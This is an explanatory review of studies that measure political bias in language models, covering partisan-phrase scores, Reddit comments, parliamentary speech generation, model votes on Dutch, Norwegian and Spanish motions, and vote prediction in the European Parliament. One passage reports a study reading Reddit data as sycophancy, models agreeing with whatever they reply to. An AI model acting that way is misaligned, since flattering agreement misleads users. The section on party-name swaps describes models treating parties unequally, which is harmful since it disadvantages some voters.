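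Rozado acknowledges that a score of zero may not be politically neutral, because phrases that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". In the two-phrase example, suppose that people with no political slant also say "gun violence" 60 percent of the time. They would score −0.09 too, and a model that wrote exactly like them would appear to lean Democratic.

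The result for RightwingGPT fits this explanation. Its policy recommendations mostly matched its intended politics, and the four methods combined placed it near the right-hand extreme, yet its vocabulary was barely Republican. If everyday English falls on the Democratic side of zero, a model has to move right before its score turns positive. But the extra training may also have changed the model's opinions more than its vocabulary. Rozado calls the everyday-English explanation speculative because there is no agreed sample of everyday English to test it on.

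Instead of comparing a model's score with zero, a researcher could compare it with the scores of human experts answering the same prompts, or of reports that the Congressional Research Service writes for members of both parties. If models and nonpartisan researchers had similar scores, the Democratic lean would look like a feature of this kind of writing. A large gap would be much stronger evidence of bias than a negative score alone. The researcher would still have to decide whose writing counts as neutral.

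Shifting the whole scale would not change the gap between conversational and base models, but the comparison has another weakness. Rozado notes that base models often write incoherently, which may make an existing political lean hard to detect. Tuning could then appear to add bias when it only made the writing coherent enough to measure.

### Subject matter and slant

"Death tax" and "estate tax" name the same thing, so the choice between them is a matter of wording. Most partisan phrases have no synonym that the other party uses, such as "marine corps", one of the Republican phrases on Rozado's list. Republicans apparently mention the Marines more, and a text that mentions them often is probably about the armed forces.

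A model's score depends partly on the subjects it writes about, which Rozado chose for this test. "Voting rights" is both one of the 27 topics and one of the phrases typical of Democrats. A model can hardly answer a question about voting rights without using the phrase, and each use moves its score to the left. The same can happen when a model writes about people. A factual profile of a senator known for gun legislation will mention "gun violence", so the score also depends partly on which senators are on the list and what they are known for.

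Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, provide some support for reading phrases as slant. They studied congressional speech from 1873 to 2016 and sorted phrases into subjects by hand. Party differences in language grew sharply from the 1990s, mostly because the parties increasingly used different words for the same subject, and less because of changes in which subjects they discussed. But this finding is about the growth of the gap, so a list of the 2,000 most partisan phrases can still contain many that only indicate a subject.

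One remedy is to count only pairs of phrases that mean the same thing. Besides the two names for the inheritance tax, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that in the 2005 dispute over Social Security pensions, Republicans said "personal account" where Democrats said "private account". A model's choice within such a pair is much easier to interpret than its total count. But there are few such pairs, and a model might use them too rarely for the score to be reliable.

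Statistical models can do something similar for a whole vocabulary. For instance, the Senate model of Hofmarcher and colleagues compares wording only within a topic, so a text about the armed forces would count as Republican only if it discussed them the way Republicans do, not merely because it mentioned the Marines.

Removing subject matter altogether would hide some bias, because the choice of subject can also be slanted. Gentzkow and colleagues give the example of the 2016 killing of 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. Within hours, Democrats were calling it a "mass shooting", which linked it to gun violence, and Republicans were calling it "radical Islamic terrorism", which linked it to national security and immigration. If a model explained the attack purely as a gun problem, its choice of subject would favor one side. A phrase count can't separate subjects the model chose from subjects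 the prompt required unless the researcher also varies the prompts.

### Chance differences in rare phrases

Counting phrases also creates a statistical problem, because most phrases are rare. Suppose two parties talk equally often and have the same speech habits. A phrase that occurs four times in the record has a 1 in 8 chance of coming entirely from one party, just as four coin tosses have a 1 in 8 chance of all landing the same way. Among 10,000 such phrases, about 1,250 would look completely partisan by chance.

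Gentzkow and colleagues show that this inflation can be many times larger than the real difference. They define partisanship as how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. To reduce the inflation, they shrank the estimated party differences so that a few chance uses of a phrase no longer counted as strong evidence. They also assigned party labels at random, so any partisanship they then measured had to come from chance.

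With the correction, Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that a listener could correctly guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech 54 percent of the time in 1873–1875, 57 percent in 1989–1990 and 73 percent in 2007–2009. Without it, partisanship in the same records appears no higher now than in the past. They also describe a measure, applied to the British House of Commons by the political scientists Peterson and Spirling, that shows substantial party differences even in made-up data where speech is unrelated to party.

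How much this affects the test on language models is uncertain. Thirteen years of congressional speech is a lot of text, and the chi-squared statistic favours common phrases, so chance probably put few phrases on the list. Chance is a bigger problem in the models' output. If a model uses only a few hundred partisan phrases, spread over a list of 2,000, its proportions will differ from both parties' proportions by chance. Rozado's score subtracts one divergence from the other, which should cancel much of this effect, but some may remain, especially when the models being compared write very different amounts.

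Another good check here would be to assign the congressional speeches at random to two imaginary parties, build new phrase lists and score the models again. If the scores from random lists often came close to the real ones, the apparent lean would mean little. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall direction, because all 20 conversational models fall on the same side, but it could more easily explain why one model ranks just above another.

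### Congressional phrases outside Congress

Even a sound list of congressional phrases may not work on other kinds of text. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with American news programmes in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. They took the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases from congressional speeches of 2015 and 2016, after dropping any that occurred fewer than 20 times in their television transcripts. They trained a regression model to predict legislators' voting positions, as measured by DW-NOMINATE, from how often each legislator used each phrase.

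The phrase model's predictions correlated with the voting scores at 0.849 on congressional data not used in training, but the model did badly on television news. Three trained research assistants rated 250 news segments, each about 800 words long, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and the model's scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.225. The segments were chosen to cover the whole political range, which normally makes a high correlation easier to reach. On another set of segments, which people had labelled for an earlier study, the correlation was 0.119.

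Word counts did track the human ratings when they were based on television vocabulary instead of congressional phrases. Dutta and colleagues adapted a method from Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy to compare the vocabulary of cable news with that of the more neutral broadcast networks. For the 224 cable segments that they could score this way, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.819. Words on television therefore carry political information, but their associations differ from those in Congress. The congressional speeches also covered only two years, while the programmes ran from 2013 to 2025, and some of the vocabulary had probably become associated with the other side or gone out of use.

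The correlation of 0.225 for television is much lower than Rozado's 0.80 for news outlets, partly because Rozado pooled a year of articles at a time, which cancelled out many random errors. If the errors in Dutta and colleagues' segments were independent, averaging 100 segments with the same slant would raise the correlation from 0.225 to about 0.92.

A larger sample does not cancel every error. The *Chicago Defender* would have scored just as strangely with ten times as many articles, because its unusual vocabulary reflected what it covered every day. Dutta and colleagues report that Gentzkow and Shapiro's scores correlated at only 0.40 with outside ratings, even among newspapers with at least 25,000 uses of the partisan phrases.

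For chatbots, this suggests using phrase scores only on large collections of answers, never on a single reply. Even a large collection may not be enough, because a chatbot's writing habits could produce errors that do not cancel out. If its developers have trained it to write "undocumented immigrants" as a matter of style, the phrase will appear in thousands of answers regardless of the policies they support. News articles are also a poor substitute for chatbot answers. Human ratings of the answers would be a better check, but nobody in these studies collected them for phrase scores.

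Dutta and colleagues obtained much better results by asking GPT-4o to rate each segment from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones. The correlation was 0.94 for segments that aired after its training data ended, so the ratings did not simply reproduce what others had written about the programmes. Ratings from four other models, from companies including xAI and DeepSeek, matched the human ratings about as well. But the centre and spread of the ratings differed between models, so even models that match human ratings well may place the midpoint differently.

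### Phrase scores on Reddit

Short texts are harder still. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied how political discussion on Reddit changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Using lists of phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record, they scored 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the site's largest political forum, from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

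After the release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved 0.003 points further left than in the same season a year earlier, and comments by conservative-leaning users moved about as far to the right. Comments that seemed to be written with a language model also moved more strongly towards the position of whatever they replied to. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the person they are answering.

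Both parts of this measurement are weak. Wang and colleagues had no record of who used a language model, so they relied on an older OpenAI detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. They labelled the 30 percent of comments with the lowest probabilities "LLM-assisted", a method that flags the same share of comments no matter how many people used ChatGPT. The detector also evidently mistook a lot of human writing for machine text, because it gave the average comment only a 29 percent probability of being written by a human, although just three of the twelve months in the sample came after ChatGPT's release.

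The slant scores also have problems. The average comment is 34 words long, and at least half of all comments score exactly zero, presumably because they contain no partisan phrase. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers and describe the two as broadly consistent. The relationships are statistically significant, but almost any relationship would be with 6.9 million comments. The strongest one explains only 0.1 percent of the variation, a correlation of about 0.03.

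Some of the phrases are also hard to interpret. "Federal income tax" appears in the published lists for both parties. "Voter ID laws" counts as Republican, though liberals use the same words when they attack such laws. This ambiguity may help explain why users the method classes as conservative-leaning wrote 50 percent of the comments and those it classes as liberal-leaning wrote only 32 percent, even though the forum has a reputation for leaning left.

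Only one comment certainly came from ChatGPT, because its author said so, and it shows the same difficulty. It is about what the Republican majority in the House of Representatives could do when some of its members refuse to back the party's candidate for Speaker. It covers the options without supporting any policy, yet it scores 0.053, about one and a half standard deviations more conservative than the average.

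The evidence for sycophancy also has a simpler explanation. A reply to a post about illegal immigration will probably repeat the words "illegal immigration" whether or not it agrees with the post. If the flagged comments follow the post's wording more closely, a phrase count will record this as a move towards the post's politics. Models may well be sycophantic on Reddit, but showing this would require a measure that distinguishes agreement from repetition.

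### Sounding like a party on request

Researchers can also compare whole speeches instead of phrases. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) tested how well language models can write speeches for the British Parliament. They assembled 447,778 speeches, given by 1,901 speakers between 2015 and 2022, from the British part of ParlaMint. They fine-tuned five fairly small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, by training them further on these speeches. They then had the original and fine-tuned models write speeches and evaluated 27,560 of the results.

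Each request named a party, its political orientation, a topic and the chamber where the speech would take place. Koniaris and colleagues used embeddings to measure how closely each generated speech resembled the requested party's real speeches. Here the embeddings were calculated for whole speeches instead of single words. They averaged the embeddings of all of each party's real speeches to get a centroid, which represents the party's typical speech. Their Party Alignment score is the cosine similarity between the generated speech's embedding and the requested party's centroid. It is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

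Their other score, Political Spectrum Alignment, uses a centroid for each political orientation, with positions from −6 for the far left to +6 for the far right. The software finds the orientation whose centroid is most similar to the generated speech, then lowers the similarity according to how far that orientation is from the requested one:

PSA = similarity to the closest centroid × (1 − distance between the two orientations / 12)

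Suppose a model is asked for a speech at −2 but writes one most like speeches at +2, with a similarity of 0.6. The distance is 4, so the score is 0.6 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.40. A speech that matched the requested side with a similarity of 0.35 would score 0.35. A fluent speech from the opposite side can therefore score higher than a clumsy one from the requested side.

Fine-tuning raised the average spectrum score of all five models and the party score of four. Yi 6B had the largest gains, from 0.34 to 0.49 in spectrum score and from 0.42 to 0.58 in party score. Mistral's party score fell from 0.52 to 0.51.

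The models could have made these gains without learning to tell the parties apart. All British politicians share certain habits, such as calling one another "my honourable friend", and a model that picks them up will move closer to every party's centroid. Unlike Rozado's measure, the party score does not subtract the similarity to rival parties. A speech written for Labour could have a similarity of 0.58 to Labour's centroid and 0.60 to the Conservatives', and it would still score 0.58. Koniaris and colleagues report that both measures distinguish between political groups to a statistically significant degree, but with so many speeches even a small difference would be significant.

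The centroids also capture more than ideology. The Conservatives led the government throughout the period, so their centroid comes partly from ministers defending policy. The Green Party's centroid is based on three people, so similarity to it may reflect their personal style and favourite subjects.

Better measures would still not turn this into a test of bias, because the model is following an instruction to imitate a particular party. A professional speechwriter can write for both Labour and the Conservatives, and you can't tell from the quality of the speeches how the writer votes. A model could write excellent speeches for every party and still favour one of them when a user asks an ordinary question, or it could imitate all the parties badly and favour none. Koniaris and colleagues make no claim about bias and leave its assessment to future work.

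Their material could support such an assessment with some changes. To look for a default leaning, a researcher could ask a model real parliamentary questions without naming a party and see which party's speeches the answers most resemble. The researcher would also need to compare the answers with neutral human answers to the same questions, for the reasons that apply to Rozado's zero.

To test equal treatment, the researcher could keep the party names and check whether the model writes better speeches for some parties than for others. Raw similarity scores would be misleading because some groups' speeches vary more than others'. Mistral scored 0.44 for members without a party affiliation, who have little reason to sound alike, while Qwen2 scored 0.66 for the bishops in the House of Lords. The researcher could score real speeches left out of the training data to estimate how high a score each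 group could reasonably get. If real Labour and Conservative speeches matched their own centroids equally well, but the model's Conservative speeches scored lower than its Labour speeches, the model would be writing less accurate speeches for Conservatives. The cause might be a slant or the mix of training data, in which Conservatives gave 59 percent of the speeches and Labour members 24 percent.

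## Asking models to vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions

A model can share a party's vocabulary without sharing its views. A vote is easier to interpret than word choice, because a model that answers "for" or "against" has taken a side. Chen and colleagues used their collections of motions to build three benchmarks, called PoliBias. They have a model vote on real motions and compare its votes with the parties' votes.

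The 2,701 Dutch motions date from 2022 to 2024 and come with the votes of 15 parties. The 10,584 Norwegian motions cover 2018 to 2024 and 9 parties, and the 2,480 Spanish initiatives cover 2016 to 2025 and 10 parties. For each motion, each model received the operative clauses and an instruction to answer "for" or "against". For the Spanish initiatives, it could also abstain. The researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer, so the votes did not vary by chance.

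### The models were old or small

Eight models voted on motions from all three parliaments: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and DeepSeek 7B. (7B means 7 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Two others specialise in one language each: NorskGPT in Norwegian and Águila 7B in Spanish. When the paper came out in January 2026, all ten were already old, small or both. Llama 2 dates from 2023, for example, and GPT-4o mini was the budget version of a 2024 model. The results therefore describe an earlier generation of models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones.

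Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *Large Means Left* (2025) used statements from a voting advice application and found that larger models leaned further left. Its measure of left-leaning bias averaged 9 percent for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14 percent for those with 32 billion and 22 percent for larger ones.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from Sweden. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models with the eight Swedish parties on 97 policy propositions, using a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree). All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but only slightly. Claude was on average 1.48 points from the Social Democrats and 1.60 from the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple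 comparisons.

### From votes to positions

Chen and colleagues wanted to place models and parties on the same map, with the economic left-right scale from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) on one axis and GAL-TAN on the other. Experts have scored the parties but not the models, so the researchers needed a way to predict positions from votes. They fitted a partial least squares (PLS) regression to the parties' votes and expert scores.

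PLS gives each motion a weight that depends on how closely the parties' votes on it follow their expert scores:

w_j ∝ Σ_i (x_ij − x̄_j) × (y_i − ȳ)

Here x_ij is party i's vote on motion j (1 for, −1 against), y_i is the party's expert score, and the barred terms are averages over all parties. A motion that only right-wing parties support gets a positive weight, one that only left-wing parties support gets a negative weight, and a unanimous vote gets zero. Each party's votes are multiplied by these weights and summed, and an ordinary regression converts the sum into a position. PLS can then repeat the process on the remaining variation.

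The table shows an invented parliament with three parties and four motions. The weights are −1 for the first two motions and +1 for the last two, and the position equals 5 + 0.75 × the weighted sum.

| Voter | Raise minimum wage | Nationalise railways | Cut business tax | Abolish inheritance tax | Weighted sum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | for | for | against | against | −4 | 2 |
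| Centre party | for | against | for | against | 0 | 5 |
| Right party | against | against | for | for | +4 | 8 |
| Always "for" | for | for | for | for | 0 | 5 |

The last voter supports every motion, including ones that contradict each other. It gets exactly the same position as the Centre party, though the two agree on only half the motions. Over thousands of motions, a voter that flipped a coin each time would also be placed near the centre, as random answers are on the Political Compass.

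To check the mapping, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time, fitted the map to the others and predicted the missing party's position. They report that votes recovered 81 to 97 percent of the variance in the expert scores, meaning that the squared prediction errors totaled 3 to 19 percent of the parties' squared distances from the average. If the parties' positions had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the typical error would be about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

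That is a good result for parties, but it doesn't show that the map works for models. A party left out of the fit usually resembles one still in it. A model may vote in a way that no party does, and the map misses most of that difference. The 14 Dutch parties with expert scores can differ from one another in at most 13 independent ways, while a new voter can differ from them on any of 2,701 motions. PLS ignores any part of a voting record that does not line up with the differences among those 14 parties, so a voter whose record is mostly of that kind ends up near the middle. The Norwegian map is based on only nine parties. Chen and colleagues got similar placements from another method, ridge regression, but they fitted it to the same parties, so it has the same limitation.

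### Where the models landed

On the Dutch map, the models have left-right scores of roughly 4 to 6, which Chen and colleagues call centre-left, and GAL-TAN scores of about 5 to 6. These GAL-TAN scores poorly fit their description of the models' social and cultural values across the three countries as "liberal–progressive". A score of 5 to 6 is in the middle of the scale or slightly to the traditional side, while the progressive parties GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, Volt and the Party for the Animals score around 1 to 2. The nearest parties on this dimension include the Christian democratic CDA and a smaller Christian party, the ChristenUnie.

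In Norway the models are further left and closer to the GAL end, near Labour, the Socialist Left, the Greens and the far-left Red Party. In Spain they lie on a diagonal between the moderate left and the centre, closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts.

Agreement rates are simpler and don't require a map. Chen and colleagues write that agreement on Dutch motions was lowest with the far-right parties PVV and FvD, but their own figures show that for five of the eight models it was lowest with the VVD, the centre-right party of the then prime minister, Mark Rutte. The table gives agreement rates for two models and shows which parties belonged to the Rutte government, which held office until July 2024.

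| Dutch party | In Rutte government | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP (socialist) | no | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (green and social democratic) | no | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| BBB (agrarian populist) | no | 68.7% | 69.8% |
| PVV (far right) | no | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| ChristenUnie (Christian) | yes | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| D66 (progressive liberal) | yes | 50.9% | 46.6% |
| FvD (far right) | no | 49.5% | 53.2% |
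| CDA (Christian democratic) | yes | 45.0% | 41.5% |
| VVD (centre-right liberal) | yes | 41.1% | 37.9% |

Both models agree with BBB more often than with D66, although a progressive voter should agree with D66 far more often. All four governing parties are in the bottom half of the table, whatever their ideology.

Norway has a similar pattern. GPT-4o mini agreed with the Red Party on 72 percent of motions, the Greens on 70 percent and the Socialist Left on 64 percent. It agreed with Labour, the main centre-left party, on only 35 percent, hardly more than with the right-wing populist Progress Party (32 percent). The Conservatives came last with 24 percent. None of the top three parties was in government between 2018 and 2024, while the other six all were at some point. The agreement rates fit poorly with the map, which places the models close to Labour even though they voted against the party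 two times out of three.

Some models do not fit the pattern at all. Mistral 7B agreed most with the Norwegian Conservatives (67 percent) and least with the Red Party (36 percent), nearly the opposite of GPT-4o mini. In Spain, Gemma 2 and Falcon3 agreed most with the far-right party Vox, at 46 and 44 percent. Gemma 2 agreed with PSOE on only 4.6 percent of initiatives. These figures are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models were consistently centre-left across the three parliaments.

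### Models that say yes to almost everything

A voter's agreement with a party depends partly on how often each of them says yes. If a model votes "for" on a share p of motions without regard to their content, and a party supports a share s, they will agree on a share

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

of the motions. The table applies this formula to three invented parties. None of the voters in it has any political views.

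| Party | Motions it supports | Agreement with a voter that is always "for" | Agreement with a voter that is "for" 90% of the time | Agreement with a coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing opposition | 75% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Right-wing opposition | 55% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Centrist government | 30% | 30% | 34% | 50% |

A voter that always chooses "for" appears left-wing and opposed to the centre only because the left-wing opposition supports the most motions. A voter that decides by coin flip agrees equally with every party, so it appears moderate.

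Chen and colleagues report no such baselines, so they do not rule out this explanation. They also don't say how often each model voted "for", but readers can estimate this from an appendix on prompt wording. The appendix gives the votes that changed under each new wording, first as a share of all motions and then as a share of the model's "for" or "against" votes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate share of motions on which the model voted that way. The table shows the results for the Dutch motions. The appendix leaves out Mistral 7B.

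| Model | Share of "for" votes | Agreement with SP | Agreement with VVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | about 91% | 74.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 88% | 77.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 87% | 77.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 85% | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 72% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 61% | 58.4% | 50.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | about 53% | 54.2% | 55.8% |

Models that voted yes more often generally looked more left-wing. Falcon3, which split its votes almost evenly between yes and no, matched the socialists' votes about as often as the VVD's.

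DeepSeek's votes had little to do with politics, since the model was apparently picking whichever option the instruction listed first. When the researchers put "against" before "for", practically all of its "for" votes became "against". Chen and colleagues write that the broad ideological patterns held under all five rewordings they tried, but this cannot be true of DeepSeek. A model that votes against everything agrees with the SP only when the SP votes against, which DeepSeek's original figures imply is between 17 and 35 percent of the time. Under the original wording, DeepSeek agreed with the SP 74 percent of the time.

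In Spain, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B came even closer to voting "for" every time. Their agreement rates with any given party, of the ten tested, differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Mistral's ten results in a later part of the experiment are percentages of its "against" votes, and all are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that it voted against only about 15 of the 2,480 initiatives. The same reasoning gives about 97 for GPT-3.5. The two models' 59 percent agreement with PSOE and 10 percent with Vox are therefore little more than the shares of initiatives that those parties supported.

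Chen and colleagues also measured each model's certainty by dividing the probability of its preferred answer by the combined probability of "for" and "against". If a model gives "for" a probability of 0.72 and "against" 0.08, its certainty is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The two GPT models nearly always scored close to 1, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of strong and stable ideological commitments. But a model that votes for every motion can also score close to 1.

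The order of the options doesn't fully explain the GPT models' yes votes, at least in the Netherlands, where reversing it changed only 7 percent of GPT-4o mini's "for" votes. The model may have voted yes because most of the motions seemed reasonable. Many propose something that sounds good on its own, and a model doesn't have to find the money or keep a coalition together. This tendency to vote yes is real, but it is not the same as being left-wing. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found the opposite tendency in Grok, which voted yes in only 6.2 percent of Swiss referendums.

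DeepSeek voted "for" on almost every motion, so it can serve as a makeshift baseline. GPT-4o mini agreed with GroenLinks-PvdA 5 points more often than DeepSeek did, with D66 4 points more and with the VVD 3 points more. It agreed with the PVV 3 points less and with FvD 4 points less. GPT-4o mini voted "for" slightly less often overall, but correcting for that does not change the direction of any of these differences. They look like a mild preference for the left and centre over the far right. The differences span about 9 points across the Dutch parties, compared with 36 for GPT-4o mini's raw agreement rates. The estimate is rough, because DeepSeek's few "against" votes may have had political causes.

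A better test would present each proposal in two opposite forms, such as one motion to raise a tax and another to rule out raising it. A model with a consistent position on the tax should support one motion and reject the other, so supporting both would show a tendency to vote yes regardless of the proposal.

### Which motions come to a vote

The result for a voter that always says "for" depends on what parliament votes on. In the four-motion example, suppose a motion to raise pensions, which the Left and Centre parties support and the Right party opposes, replaces the motion to cut business tax. Refitting moves this voter from 5 to about 4.1, so it now seems to lean left, though only the agenda has changed.

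Louwerse and Van Vonno (2024), in *Parliamentary Politics in the Netherlands*, explain that a member of the Dutch parliament can introduce a motion during any plenary debate with little effort. Motions are visible to the public and force other parties to take a stance, but only motions of no confidence bind the government. The number of motions has grown from a few hundred a year in the 1970s to more than 5,000 a year in the early 2020s.

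Governing parties have their own reasons to vote against motions. Louwerse and Van Vonno write that these parties' members are expected to support the government loyally, so a motion that criticises a minister can unite opposition parties that agree on little else. On 6 June 2023, after a debate on the government's annual accounts, the lower house voted on a motion by Pepijn van Houwelingen of the far-right FvD. The official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verantwoordingsdebat over het jaar 2022* (2023), lists the socialists, the greens (GroenLinks), the social democrats, the PVV and FvD among the motion's supporters, but none of the four governing parties. A model that backed this motion would have moved closer to both GroenLinks and the PVV.

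A party may also vote against a motion on principle, for reasons unrelated to its content. In 2024 Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the CDA, proposed limiting the number of motions. In a written reply to other parties, the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024), he complained that many motions were superfluous, duplicated others, could not be carried out or lacked proper funding. He explained that the CDA votes in principle against motions that only express an opinion, because at worst they exist to taunt other parties. If a model supports such a motion and the CDA votes against it, the benchmark counts a political disagreement even though the CDA may agree with what the motion says.

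Some parties also propose far more motions than others. If small left-wing parties write a large share of the motions and vote for their own, a model that votes for most motions will look left-wing. NL Times' *PVV skipped a third of parliamentary debates* (2025) reports that the PVV, then by far the largest party, submitted relatively few motions in the 2024–25 parliamentary year. The SP's five members submitted twice as many, according to Caribbean Focus. These figures are only an illustration, because most of that year falls outside the Dutch benchmark.

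The Dutch benchmark also seems incomplete. Chen and colleagues say they collected all motions from 2022 to 2024, a total of 2,701. But according to the annual statistics of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in *Staat van de Kamer 2023* (2024), it voted on 4,146 motions in 2022 and 2,941 in 2023. Even if all the benchmark's motions came from those two years, they would be only 38 percent of the total. The researchers do not explain the gap. If the missing motions are a random selection, the loss does little harm, but if they come mostly from certain months or debates, the benchmark's mix of subjects could be quite different from that of the full set.

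A researcher could reduce the influence of the politicians who table the motions by selecting equal numbers of motions that only the left-wing opposition supported and motions that only the right-wing opposition supported. A model that always voted "for" would then agree with each side half the time. Reporting results separately by the party that tabled each motion would also help, and the Dutch and Norwegian data already identify that party.

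### Adding a party's name

Another experiment in the study avoids many of these problems. Chen and colleagues repeated the vote on every motion, but now the instruction said that the motion came from a particular party. They did this for each party in the parliament, without changing the motion itself. If the model's vote changes, the party's name is the likely cause. This is entity bias, and the researchers measure it with the Entity Bias Index:

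EBI(x) = (1/n) × Σ_i [R(x, i) − R(−, i)] × 100%

Here n is the number of motions, R(x, i) is the model's vote on motion i when the instruction names party x, and R(−, i) is its vote when the instruction names no party. A vote counts as 1 for "for" and 0 for "against". Suppose a model supports 6 of 10 motions when the instruction names no party. When the instruction attributes the same motions to party x, the model opposes 3 of those 6 and supports 1 it had opposed. The index is (1 − 3) / 10, or −20 percent.

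This test needs no ideology scale because it compares the model only with itself. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a motion is left-wing, where the party stands or why the party voted as it did. A model that votes for every motion correctly gets an index of zero, because the party's name doesn't change its votes.

The published results show separately what percentage of a model's "for" votes became "against" and what percentage of its "against" votes became "for", rather than using the formula directly. If these were percentages of all motions, Llama 2's score of 86 percent for votes that turned in favour of BBB would be impossible, because it had voted against only about 39 percent of Dutch motions. The table gives the percentage of "for" votes that three models changed to "against" when shown a party's name.

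| Party named | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | 2.4% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| Netherlands: VVD (centre-right) | 10.2% | 25.3% | 14.6% |
| Netherlands: PVV (far right) | 20.7% | 52.7% | 48.7% |
| Norway: Socialist Left (left) | 1.2% | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| Norway: Conservatives (centre-right) | 2.7% | 2.5% | 38.7% |
| Norway: Progress Party (right-wing populist) | 4.2% | 14.9% | 54.3% |
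| Spain: PSOE (centre-left) | 9.3% | 13.2% | 41.8% |
| Spain: PP (centre-right) | 21.5% | 21.7% | 57.2% |
| Spain: Vox (far right) | 53.4% | 57.0% | 73.9% |

These numbers give GPT-4o mini an index of about −17 percent for the PVV and close to zero for the SP. The models opposed motions they had just supported, most often when the supposed author was a far-right or right-wing populist party. This is much stronger evidence of bias than the agreement rates.

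The strength of the effect varies. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini's bias against right-wing parties as especially strong in all three countries, but in Norway it withdrew only 4 percent of its "for" votes even for the Progress Party. Being far from the mainstream seems to matter as well as being on the right. In Spain, GPT-4o mini withdrew 21.3 percent of its "for" votes for both the far-left Catalan party CUP and the PP. Llama 3 withdrew 45 percent for DENK, a small Dutch party that Chen and colleagues group with the left, and only 15 percent for the VVD.

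For some models, naming any party changed the answers. Llama 2 switched most of its Spanish "against" votes to "for" whichever party the instruction named, and Falcon3 withdrew between 27 and 79 percent of its Dutch "for" votes, depending on the party. These changes may come from the extra words in the instruction. Testing a made-up party name, or a phrase such as "from a member of parliament", would show how much any added label changes the votes, but Chen and colleagues report no such control. Without one, comparing parties within the same model is safer than interpreting any figure on its own.

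Swapping party names also creates unlikely combinations, such as a PVV motion to admit more refugees. A human legislator would suspect a trick or a hidden purpose in such a motion, and a model might reasonably respond the same way. To test this, a researcher could leave out motions that clash with the named party's known positions and check whether swapping the names still reduces the model's support.

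## Whether models handle all parties' speeches equally well in the European Parliament

Researchers test for equal treatment by giving a model the same task on every party's speeches, such as predicting votes, translating or summarising, and comparing how well it does for each party. They do not ask the model for its opinions. The European Parliament suits these tests because its members come from hundreds of national parties, speak in 24 official languages and mostly sit in a handful of political groups, from the radical left to the far right.

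### Predicting how a speaker voted

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, built EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 speeches to 969 roll-call votes. They took the votes from HowTheyVote.eu, a website that covers the Parliament's terms since 2019. A model receives the topic of a debate and one member's speech in the original language, and has to vote "for" or "against" as that member would. The researchers left out abstentions. (They also studied how the speaker's gender affects the predictions.)

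About 83 percent of the speeches came from members who voted "for", so a model could score well by always answering "for", much as several models did on the Dutch motions. Yang and colleagues therefore made a test set of 1,548 speeches with equal numbers of "for" and "against" votes, and a development set of the same size and balance.

GPT-4o predicted 84.2 percent of the votes correctly. Yang and colleagues compared this with two simple rules. Assuming that each speaker voted the way their group did most often in the training data gave the right answer 65.3 percent of the time. Assuming that each speaker voted the way most of their group did in that particular vote gave the right answer 88.3 percent of the time. The second rule requires the results of the vote itself, so Yang and colleagues treat its score as a rough upper limit. A careful reader could still beat it, because members who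 are about to break with their group may say so in their speech.

The other models scored between 67.1 percent (Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model) and 83.1 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash). All five date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

The models needed the text of the speeches to predict votes. When GPT-4o was given only the topic and the speaker's gender, its accuracy fell to 50.4 percent. Its published scores imply that it answered "against" for only about 1 percent of the speeches, so it was almost always answering "for", which is right half the time on a balanced set, rather than guessing at random. The fall also suggests that GPT-4o had not memorised how each vote went, although the text of a speech could still trigger recall of the vote.

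Translating the speeches first also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Its score dropped to 78.1 percent when GPT-4o did the translation, 76.4 percent with Google Translate and 75.8 percent with T5, an older language model. A service that translates debates before analysing them would therefore misjudge more speakers, especially those from any party whose speeches are translated less well.

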